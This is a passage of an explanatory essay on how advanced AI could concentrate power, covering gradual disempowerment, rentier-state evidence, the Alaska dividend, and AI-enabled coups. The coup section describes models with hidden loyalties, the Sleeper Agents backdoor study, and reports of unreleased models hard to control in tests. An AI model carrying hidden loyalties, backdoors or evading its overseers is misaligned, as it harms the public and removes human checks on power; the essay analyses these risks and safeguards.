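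Pensions are weaker evidence than they look, though. Most pensioners paid taxes for decades, and most workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves. A billionaire in an automated economy has no such reason to support a UBI. Today a large working population also pays for the people who cannot work, whereas after AGI a small group of owners might pay for nearly everyone else. But if nearly everyone received transfers, nearly every voter would have a reason to defend them. Trammell and Ho's objection is therefore strong as long as elections still decide policy, but it gives much less reason to think that they would continue to.

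Trammell and Ho also say the arrangement could break down after a shock, or if the rich renegotiated it among themselves. Carvalho's self-sufficient family would still need other rich families to respect its property, so it would have reason to pay for courts and police. But the rich could maintain a legal system that covered only themselves.

### Losing influence without a seizure of power

In these theories, an elite decides whether to share its power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence without anyone deciding to take it from them, a process they call gradual disempowerment. It would not require a sudden leap in AI abilities or a plot by AI systems.

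*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though imperfectly, and that people keep them doing so in two ways. They do it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it, usually without noticing, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. A café serves coffee people like because customers have wages to spend, and a law usually passes through officials who can object to it. If AI took over the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. AI would also be better at pursuing whatever economies, cultures and states already reward, including things that are bad for people.

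Competition would push firms to hand decisions to AI, because a firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide quickly. Household spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and most households pay for it with their wages. As wages shrank, production would depend less on what people want.

Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread. Until now, an ideology that ruined its followers eventually ran out of people to spread it. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could remove that limit. The paper's example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and social media posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could make other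 companies' models behave like it. The harm was small, so this is evidence that machines can help preserve a cultural pattern, but not that such patterns would come to dominate.

States might adopt AI to keep up with rivals, cut costs and control their populations. Lawmakers could come to rely on it to write laws and even to tell them what the law is. Police could use it to predict protests and stop them before they began, which would remove a check on governments.

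Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have less and less influence over what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot secure even their basic needs or freedoms.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer while most activity serves AI operations | AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and necessities become unaffordable |
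| Culture | Human art flourishes but matters little beside what machines produce | People cannot understand the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | Services run well and elections continue, but people cannot follow or influence decisions | The state treats people as a threat, under laws they cannot understand |

They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach a wider audience, but their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

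Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can spread harm to one another as well as correct one another's failures. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes. Attempts at repair can also move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from the economy but makes them dependent on the government, whereas at present the government depends on its citizens' taxes. This is a good reason not to treat a generous universal basic income as a complete answer. Similarly, asking the government to protect people from harmful AI-made culture would give it more power over what they see and hear.

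The argument that most people would lose influence is stronger than the argument that everyone would. If a few humans owned the machines, they would still have money to spend and would decide what the machines made, so humanity would keep some influence even though most people had lost theirs. For everyone to lose it, the owners would also have to hand their decisions to AI systems and become unable to take them back. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push owners that way, since anyone who held out would fall behind. The strength of that pressure depends on how much human oversight slows down a firm or a state, which nobody has measured. AI advisers that served their users faithfully might also warn them before they lost control, although Kulveit and colleagues do not think that aligning individual systems would be enough.

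They suggest ways to detect the process, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. They also propose limits on what AI systems may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because people gain more by evading a rule that gives up more value. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Their suggestion that the process could end in human extinction is the most speculative claim in the paper.

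### Could people keep the vote but lose its value?

Voting rights and courts do not depend on labour alone. Retired and unemployed people have the same vote as everyone else, and a court can rule for someone who has never held a job. Once these institutions exist, parties have to compete for votes, and judges, journalists and civil servants have their own reasons to defend them. Citizens could lose influence while these institutions survived only if something changed how voters choose or how governments act on election results.

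Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a feedback loop between inequality and weakened democracy. High inequality gives the wealthy more influence over policy and feeds corruption, populism and public discontent. A weaker democracy is then less able to reduce inequality, so inequality rises again. If every rise in inequality caused a further rise half as large, the total increase would level off at twice the initial one. If each further rise were as large as the last, inequality would keep rising. Bell and Korinek do not estimate how strong the loop is, but they warn that mass displacement of workers could make it run quickly. Their remedies include stronger unions, public funding of election campaigns and letting citizens allocate part of the public budget.

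Some evidence supports the first half of the loop. Carvalho cites studies finding that wealthy Americans already have far more influence over policy than the middle class or the poor. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, warn that further concentration of wealth and power could leave only the façade of democracy. The effect of unemployment is less predictable. Dorrell notes that German unemployment was just over 30% in 1933, the year Hitler took power. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed that year, but the United States remained a democracy and created Social Security two years later.

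Citizens could also lose political power through persuasion. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models elites that need a majority to carry out a policy and can pay to change people's opinions. If 80% of people support a policy and the elite decides to drop it, it has to win over 30% of the population. If support is 52%, it has to win over only 2%. An elite that rules alone doesn't know which policy it will want next year, so it gradually moves opinion towards an even split to make later changes easier. The cheaper persuasion becomes, the faster this happens.

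Two rival elites that take turns in power instead have a reason to move opinion away from an even split, because an evenly split public is just as easy for the other side to win over. Suppose getting its way is worth 1 to each elite, and shifting a fraction *x* of the population costs 10*x*². An elite would overturn an 80% majority, at a cost of 0.9, but not a 90% majority, at a cost of 1.6. Its rival can therefore protect a policy by pushing support for it above about 82%. If AI cut the cost to 3*x*², no majority would be safe, because overturning even unanimous support would cost only 0.75. In Kunievsky's simulations with low persuasion costs, opinion drifts back to an even split.

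In this model, votes are free and correctly counted, but elites choose what public opinion will be. Kunievsky doesn't assume that the elites are selfish, and they could be trying to win support for policies that would help people. The model leaves out anyone else who might change people's minds, such as journalists, churches, unions or friends. We can therefore learn from it what elites would want to do with cheap persuasion, but little about how often they would succeed.

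AI could also make it easier for citizens to organise. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a revolt fails unless enough people join, and nobody knows in advance how many others will, which is also a problem in ordinary politics. With a capable AI assistant, a tenants' group with no money could read a city budget, draft a legal complaint and find out how many neighbours would come to a meeting. This work used to take paid staff, so citizens might gain more than companies and governments, which already have such staff.

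The benefit would depend on who controlled the assistants. Carvalho warns that the suppliers of the leading models could deny access to people and organisations they disliked, or quietly give them a worse version, which would be hard to prove. Open-weight models would reduce that risk for anyone who could get the compute to run them.

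## What do countries that live on resource income show?

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes. Hossein Mahdavy published the earliest modern study of a rentier state, mostly about Iran, in 1970. Many writers on AI, including those who warn of an "intelligence curse", expect governments living on AI income to behave like those of rentier states.

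Saudi Arabia and Oman are well-off countries whose rulers have spent heavily on public jobs and services. Their citizens have little say in how they are governed, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper arguing for taxes on AI use, wrongly groups both countries with Venezuela, saying that most citizens of all three live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them.

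### How oil money could protect a ruler

If a country of a million people has no oil and its government needs $5 billion a year, it has to raise $5,000 per person in taxes. Officials must find out what people earn, and people who resent the tax can hide their income or demand a say in how the government spends the money. If the government instead receives $8 billion a year from oil, it can abolish taxes, and people have less reason to ask where the money goes.

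It also has $3 billion left over. It can spend some of that on patronage, meaning jobs, contracts and subsidies for people who might otherwise oppose the ruler. The rest can pay for police, soldiers and surveillance to use against anyone who still does. A government that collected most of its revenue from a few AI companies could do all of this too.

Patronage works because the ruler can take it away. A civil servant who joins a protest may lose their job, but officials have much less to threaten people with when a payment goes to everyone by law. This matters for proposals to share AI income, but only if the government follows the law.

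### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the theory in 2001 with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even at similar levels of income, and the pattern held outside the Middle East too. But Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences could explain both a country's politics and its dependence on oil.

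Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by following each country over a long period, in some cases from 1800. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight became less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen became more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear relationship. Haber and Menaldo also found no resource curse in statistical tests on up to 163 countries.

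In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Their first objection is that Haber and Menaldo had no control group. Oil countries did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved further and faster, so oil may have slowed democratisation.

Their second objection is that most of the years since 1800 provide no evidence about oil's effects, because no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person until 1918. Even then, a handful of Western companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, just as prices were soaring.

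From 1940 to 1980, autocracies with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it, if "significant" means at least $100 of oil per person a year. With a threshold of $500, they did so about five times as often. When Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's own statistical model but allowed the effect of oil on democracy to change around 1980, the later effect was negative.

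The size of the effect is uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score on a 0 to 100 democracy scale by 1 point over five years if the change came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross calculate that oil explains about 4.5% of the variation in democracy scores within authoritarian oil producers, so it is one influence among many. They say they cannot prove that government control of the profits caused the change, because the data on nationalisation are too poor.

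Later work mostly supports them. The political scientist Ranjit Lall filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates and found a negative effect only after the nationalisations. *Oil discoveries and democracy* compares individual countries with an estimate of how each would have developed without its oil, and puts the level of democracy 8% lower on average after the peak of discoveries.

*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013), a meta-analysis pooling the results of many earlier studies, found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied a good deal between regions. Wider economic and political institutions seemed to influence the link more than whether a country had previously been a democracy. Given the regional differences, the history of the Middle East may account for some of what researchers attribute to oil.

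Together, these studies make it likely that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since the 1970s. They provide much weaker evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies. Andersen and Ross note that in other research oil income has no average effect on countries that are already democratic.

### Norway had its institutions first

Norway is the usual example of a country that stayed democratic after finding oil. It had a constitution from 1814 and universal suffrage by 1913. When companies found its first major oil field in 1969, it already had competing parties, independent courts and a tax system that reached nearly everyone, and Norwegians could use those institutions to argue about the oil money. Where oil comes before such institutions, a ruler can use the money to stop them from forming.

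Norway's parliament created what is now the Government Pension Fund Global in 1990, and the state made the first deposit in 1996. The state pays its net oil and gas revenue into the fund, which invests only abroad. This keeps oil money from driving up prices at home. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which they first estimated at 4% a year and lowered to 3% in 2017. They can spend more in a recession and less in a boom. The rule is a political agreement, so parliament could break it.

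Norway's fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or roughly $350,000 per person. Three per cent of that is a little over $10,000 a person each year. The money goes into the government budget, where it covers about a quarter of spending, rather than to individuals as cheques.

Taxes pay for most of the rest. Norway therefore has oil wealth without being much of a rentier state, and its government still needs people to work and pay taxes. We can't tell from this case whether Norway's old institutions or its continuing need for taxpayers protected its democracy. An AI-rich democracy might start with institutions as good as Norway's and then lose its taxpayers.

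Venezuela is a warning against relying on elections alone. It had elected governments from 1958, when oil was already its main export, but its democracy collapsed under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. Oil was probably only part of the reason, since Venezuela also had weak parties, widespread corruption and a long economic decline.

### Could Alaskans protect their dividend?

Alaska is a test of whether voters can protect a payment they all receive. In the 1970s state legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million from the North Slope oil fields. Voters responded in 1976 by amending the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. Governor Jay Hammond also wanted residents to receive part of the fund's earnings. According to the Center for Global Development (2016), he believed that people who received a dividend would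 stop later politicians from raiding the savings or changing the payment formula.

The first version of Alaska's dividend favoured long-standing residents, and the US Supreme Court struck it down. Since 1982 nearly everyone who has lived in the state for a year, including children, has received an equal share. Someone who qualified for every dividend would have collected about $54,000 over 43 years, according to Commonwealth North, an Alaskan public-policy forum. That is useful extra income, but far too little to live on.

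Hammond's prediction held for 34 years. In 2016, oil revenue had fallen and the state had a large deficit, so Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. The dividend fell from more than $2,000 to $1,022, as the Juneau Empire reported in *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*. Three current and former legislators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court (2017) ruled that the constitution did not let lawmakers reserve the fund's income for a particular purpose, so the dividend had to go through the annual budget like any other spending.

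The payment has varied widely since then (Juneau Empire; Fortune, 2025; Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026).

| Year | Dividend per person | What affected the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last year under the old formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | The governor's veto |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Includes about $650 for energy costs |
| 2023 | $1,312 | Set in the state budget |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Includes $298 for energy costs |
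| 2025 | $1,000 | The old formula would have given about $3,800 |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 for energy costs |

The formula is still in state law, but lawmakers don't follow it. For 2025 they wrote the $1,000 figure directly into the annual budget bill, as Chilkat Valley News reported.

The fight is hard to settle because the dividend and the government now both depend on the fund's earnings. Since 2018 the state has used those earnings to help balance its budget, under a law that caps withdrawals at about 5% of the fund's value. Alaska has no personal income tax, and the fund supplies more than 66% of the state's annual revenue, according to the *Mid Fiscal Year Review* (2026) of the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC), which manages the fund.

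In April 2026 a committee of Alaska's House put a dividend of about $3,800 into its draft budget, while Senate leaders still wanted $1,000, according to KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). With a little over 600,000 people eligible, the committee's dividend would cost at least $2.3 billion, well over half of the $4 billion the state plans to withdraw this financial year. A $1,000 dividend would take about 15%, leaving the rest for schools, roads and police.

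Mike Dunleavy, who succeeded Walker as governor, asked for a dividend based on the formula in all eight of his budgets, according to the Juneau Independent, but could not get lawmakers to return to it. In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, suggested ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000, as Stone (2026) reported in *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*.

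In the election that November, the Republican Bernadette Wilson promised dividends so large that they would probably have broken the cap on withdrawals, according to KNBA's *Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins leads in Alaska governor's race* (2026). She won about 28% of first-choice votes. Inquisitr's *Kreiss-Tomkins becomes first Alaska Democrat elected governor since 1998, AP projects* reported that the winner, the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, got just over half and plans a "moderate" dividend and a constitutional amendment to tighten the limits on withdrawals. The promise of much more cash was not enough to win, though the election wasn't only about the dividend.

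Hammond was right about the savings but wrong about the formula. The fund held $91.9 billion in June 2026, according to APFC (2026). The constitution requires the state to keep the fund's principal invested, but it doesn't mention the dividend, which rests on ordinary law. Inflation can still erode the principal. In the 2026 financial year, lawmakers didn't make the transfer of about $1.5 billion needed to keep it in step with inflation.

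Cutting the dividend also hurt poorer Alaskans most. A family of four that loses $1,000 per person loses $4,000, which is 10% of a $40,000 income but 1% of a $400,000 income. ISER (2026), a research institute at the University of Alaska Anchorage, compared ways to close the state's deficit and found that a smaller dividend was the most regressive option it evaluated, worse for low earners than a sales tax or a flat income tax. Every voter has a reason to defend a universal payment, but richer voters may prefer losing it to paying an income tax.

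### Did the dividend stop people working?

Economists have long worried that people who receive unconditional payments will work less. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, looked for this in Alaska. Everyone in the state gets the dividend, so they could not compare Alaskans who received it with Alaskans who did not. Instead, they built a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states chosen to match the real one before 1982, and compared the two afterwards.

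The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with a job. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some of these people may have cut their hours, and others may have been new to work. Earlier research on lottery winners implied that the extra income alone would cut employment by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think that spending the dividend created enough local jobs to offset this, but their evidence is indirect.

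The result is reassuring for a modest payment in an economy that needs workers. The average family received about $3,900 a year, so few people could have lived on it. If machines did most of the work, it would matter much less whether a dividend discouraged people from working, and the extra spending might create few jobs. Alaska is better evidence of how a dividend survives politically than of how people would live on one after AGI.

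### Where AI income differs from oil

Unlike an oil field, AI profits can move between countries. Irwin and colleagues point out that technology companies can transfer ownership of software to affiliates in low-tax countries. In this respect AI today resembles oil before the 1970s, when foreign companies used favourable contracts and internal prices to keep most of the profit. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil began to protect autocrats only once their governments controlled the money. A government that never managed to tax AI companies would be short of money, and the companies would hold much of the power. Data centres are harder to move than profits, so countries that host them have something to tax.

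AI income could also be far larger than oil income. Andersen and Ross estimate the effect of an extra $2,618 of oil income per person. Pay and benefits in the United States come to more than $40,000 a year per resident, roughly ten times as much after adjusting for inflation. If most of that income went to AI companies instead, it would be far outside the range of most countries in the data, so we can't simply multiply the effect by ten. A government with that much money could afford both generous services and heavy policing, and the evidence from oil states doesn't show which it would prefer.

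Oil states still need workers. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's oil output and helped bring down the Shah, even though he had a large army and a feared secret police. Several Gulf states rely on migrants, who cannot vote and can lose the right to stay, but these states still need people to run hospitals, guard borders and keep the oil flowing. If AI could do all of these jobs, citizens would have less leverage than they have in any oil state, so the record of oil states may understate the danger.

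AI companies depend on other countries in ways that oil producers do not. Most of the world's advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan, and companies have to keep replacing them as newer ones arrive. Many AI companies also earn much of their money from foreign customers, who could switch to a rival or demand changes. This dependence would give outsiders some leverage over a government that lived on AI income. They would not necessarily use it to help that government's citizens, since countries that import oil have rarely refused to buy it from autocrats.

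## Could a company, a government or a small group take control?

Oil money has mostly helped rulers stay in office. AI could also help others take power, or help an elected government remove the limits on its power. Writers on "extreme power concentration" describe three outcomes, and each would need a different remedy.

| Outcome | How it would happen | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A few firms dominate the economy for good | They outcompete everyone else, perhaps without breaking any law | A government willing to tax, regulate or break them up |
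| A government escapes its checks | It uses AI to get around courts, officials and voters, in steps that may each look legal | Courts, elections and officials that are still independent |
| A small group seizes power | A leader, some officers or a company's executives take over in days or weeks | Soldiers, officials and crowds who refuse to go along |

A firm that dominated the economy might use its money to capture a government, and a government no longer constrained by checks on its power could seize the firm.

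### How money, office and force turn into one another

The sociologist Michael Mann divides social power into four kinds: ideological, economic, military and political. People often have a lot of one kind and little of the others. A billionaire, for example, has economic power but can't order an arrest.

Turning one kind of power into another has always required other people's cooperation. A billionaire who wants a law changed needs lobbyists, candidates and eventually voters. A general who wants to govern needs officers who will follow orders and civil servants who will keep working. Any of these people can refuse, ask for something in return or leak the plan.

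If AI did the work of campaigners, strategists and soldiers, it would be easier to turn wealth into political power. Wealthy companies or individuals could buy persuasion and political strategy by paying for compute. A small group could hold a capital city by force without needing thousands of conscripts to point guns at their neighbours. People with political power can also use it to gain economic power through contracts, licences and state shareholdings. All of this could happen without a single AI company dominating the market, because chip makers and other owners of capital could spend their income in the same way.

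Mann's scheme is useful for sorting threats, but it doesn't show how much of one kind of power it takes to gain another. Candidates who outspend their opponents often lose, so money is not a very effective way to win office today, and nobody has measured how much more effective AI would make it. Political power deserves the most attention, because a government that controls the police and writes the rules of ownership can redistribute or concentrate the other kinds of power.

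### Coups that need fewer people

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building anyway and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

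In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove that need. They worry that people's reluctance to cooperate would then no longer be an obstacle.

Suppose a coup depends on 100 people, any one of whom could stop it, and each is 95% likely to go along. If they decide independently, the chance that they all go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%. If machines cut the number of people to 10, the chance rises to about 60%. But real people don't decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mostly try to end up on the winning side, so a hundred of them may all comply because each expects the others to. The 0.6% is therefore too low, but replacing people with obedient machines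 would still help the plotters, because the machines would follow orders whatever the coup's chances of success.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- **Loyal replacements.** If AI systems took over the work of soldiers and officials and answered only to the person at the top, nobody in the chain of command could refuse an unlawful order.
- **Hidden loyalties.** A system could appear to serve everyone while secretly favouring whoever had shaped it. Many institutions might adopt it before anyone noticed, and if it helped to build later systems, it might pass the loyalty on.
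- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have the sole use of models far better than anyone else's, which would be like having a huge secret staff of experts in strategy, persuasion and cyber operations.

The evidence for these routes to a takeover is uneven. No one has carried out a coup with AI. Loyal replacements depend on how armies choose to design and buy their systems, and most armies still rely on people. Hidden loyalties have some laboratory support. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that a language model trained to misbehave only when it saw a particular cue kept doing so after standard safety training. That behaviour is much simpler than pursuing a political aim with patience and judgement. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, since the leading laboratories have stronger models than those they sell. The risk depends on how large that lead becomes.

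Many of the proposed safeguards would restore some of the obstacles to seizing power that people used to provide. Developers would publish rules barring their models from helping anyone take power illegitimately, and train the models to follow them. Outsiders would audit the systems for hidden loyalties. Laboratories would tell several independent bodies what their best models can do and how they are using them, and would share access so that no faction had the strongest tools to itself. Armies would buy AI systems from more than one supplier, and those systems would follow the law even when a commander did not.

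Davidson and colleagues want these rules in place before AI can do much to help a coup. Almost everyone gains from a rule against coups while nobody knows who could attempt one, but anyone who gained that ability would have a reason to resist the rule. The proposal's weakness is that heads of government and of AI companies, who are best placed to abuse AI, would also have to adopt most of the safeguards.

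### Who has the stronger hand in 2026?

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has tested whether a company can limit what a government does with its AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would not back down over the possible use of its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February, President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California found one such designation illegal, but in September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different rule, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

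The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that what counted was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Because the company builds restrictions into Claude, the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would block uses the contract allowed. The ruling matters for safeguards against coups, because a model that refuses certain orders also has built-in restrictions. It doesn't forbid such limits, but it lets the Pentagon stop buying from a supplier that insists on them and bar its contractors from using the product in their defence work. Anthropic could still sell to other federal agencies and to everyone else, so the government could punish the refusal but did not force the company to give in.

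The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, puts much less pressure on the companies. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The signatories promised four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal duties. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method, and that the companies meet to write the standards themselves. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting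 but did not sign, nor did Jeff Bezos of Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

At a follow-up meeting with officials in December, the six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. By that date they will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A company that missed a deadline would be embarrassed and perhaps lose goodwill, which matters to firms that want federal contracts. The accord is therefore evidence that the companies could still get the terms they wanted in public, while the deadlines suggest that they did not want to ignore the White House.

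In private, the government has been more forceful. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine leading models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, took a key role in the scheme and wanted access to "all" models, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Some lawmakers were already complaining that the administration's strategy was "ad-hoc", according to Tucker's Defense One article *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026).

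Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google then told the government that their models were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause that work. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report, VandeHei (2026) could not establish whether all of them did, but reported that officials had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, "like a secret regulatory regime". If so, the scheme is voluntary mostly in name. But the government learned of the danger from the companies, and VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill to test the best models and deal with an encryption crisis. Officials who have to rely on companies for warnings may not know which models to stop, even though they can stop them.

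VandeHei considers the pause smart and proactive, and there is a good case for keeping the details of a weakness in encryption secret. That case doesn't extend to keeping the regime's existence secret, because courts, Congress and voters can't check powers they don't know the government is using.

Washington has also been buying into technology companies. By October the administration had announced 43 deals, worth about $30 billion in total, for shares or for warrants that it may later swap for shares, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Its largest chip holding is 9.9% of Intel, bought for $8.9 billion in August 2025. The stake's value rose as high as $61 billion, then fell to roughly $41 billion. About $5.7 billion of the purchase price came from unused grants under an earlier law, and Trump had called for Intel's chief executive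 to resign weeks before the deal, according to The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026).

The Intel stake carries no seat on the board, so the shares give the government little say. Its influence came from grants and public pressure, which it had before it owned anything. The administration gained more control over US Steel by taking a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions however small the holding. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had discussed offering 5%, which would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking, more than twice the cost of every deal so far. A government with that much money in one laboratory might hesitate to regulate it, and rivals would have reason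 to doubt that officials were treating them fairly.

On this evidence, the US government has more power than the companies when it chooses to use it. It can exclude a supplier, hold back a model and bargain for shares, while the companies' main advantages are that they know more and make something the government wants. A company seems very unlikely to take over the state. A more realistic worry is that officials and a few executives will settle important questions privately, and that neither side will expose the other because each needs the other too much.

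Employees are another check. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that in November more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios about unreleased models at the two companies that were hard or impossible to control in tests. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, and members of Congress took up the warning the same day. Laboratories need their employees for now, but if AI did most of the research, fewer humans would be able to notice a problem and report it.

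### Rivals, slow organisations and courts

A small group would find it hard to seize power with AI if others had AI that was nearly as good. OpenAI and Anthropic say their researchers found the weaknesses in encryption independently, so neither had the discovery to itself for long. Open-weight models are only some months behind the leading models, and several governments can pay for models of their own.

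Davidson and colleagues answer that the lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take that possibility seriously but have found little sign of it in their tests. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks where success is easy to check and on tasks where it is not.

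Foreign rivals protect a country's people much less than domestic rivals do. A Chinese laboratory as good as the American ones would limit American power abroad, but it would not protect Americans if their government escaped its checks. Foreign competition can even weaken restraint. In September, Trump rejected calls from AI executives to slow development, citing the race with China.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this limits how fast AI transforms society more than model progress does. They disagree with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. But they call AI transformative and think institutions need serious reform, so they also disagree with people who want to protect existing arrangements for their own sake. Because they expect capable models to stay widely available, they favour making society more resilient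 over restricting the technology to a few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and stressed how slowly AI spreads into work where mistakes are dangerous.

This is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, and people keep their leverage while employers and governments still need them. It is weaker evidence against a coup, because a ruler who wanted obedient guards could move faster than most employers. A hospital system has to retrain thousands of staff and satisfy regulators before it changes how it works. The ruler would need to automate only a few units, could order them to change, and might accept an error rate that no hospital would.

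Courts can constrain a government over AI, as a California judge did by ruling against the Pentagon. But they are slow. Seven months passed between Anthropic's designation and the appeal ruling in Washington, which would be too long in an emergency. Courts also depend on officials to carry out their orders. South Korea's court could remove a president because the police, the army and the civil service accepted its decision.

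### A shared project or assessors on the inside

Several researchers want to spread control of AGI among countries before anyone has it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which Hadshar co-wrote, draws on the history of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. The United States could have built such a network alone, but it chose a joint system, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War. In 1964 it signed temporary agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

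Intelsat's voting rules gave the United States limited control. It began with 60.1% of the votes and its share could never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so for these decisions the United States had to win over at least one European country. The temporary agreements committed members to renegotiate, and in 1973 the permanent ones capped the American share at 40%. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, five years after its founding.

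Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty. The founders would be the United States and eight allies that share intelligence with it or supply essential parts of the chip industry. They would ban the training of frontier models outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders.

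To get from 52% to two thirds, the United States would need the votes of almost all the 15% of equity held by the other eight founders, unless later members joined in. But the plan lets companies buy up to 23% of the equity without receiving votes. If they bought all of it and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold at least 52 of every 77 votes, or 67.5%. That would be enough to reach two thirds alone, and only the rule that counts founders by head would restrain it.

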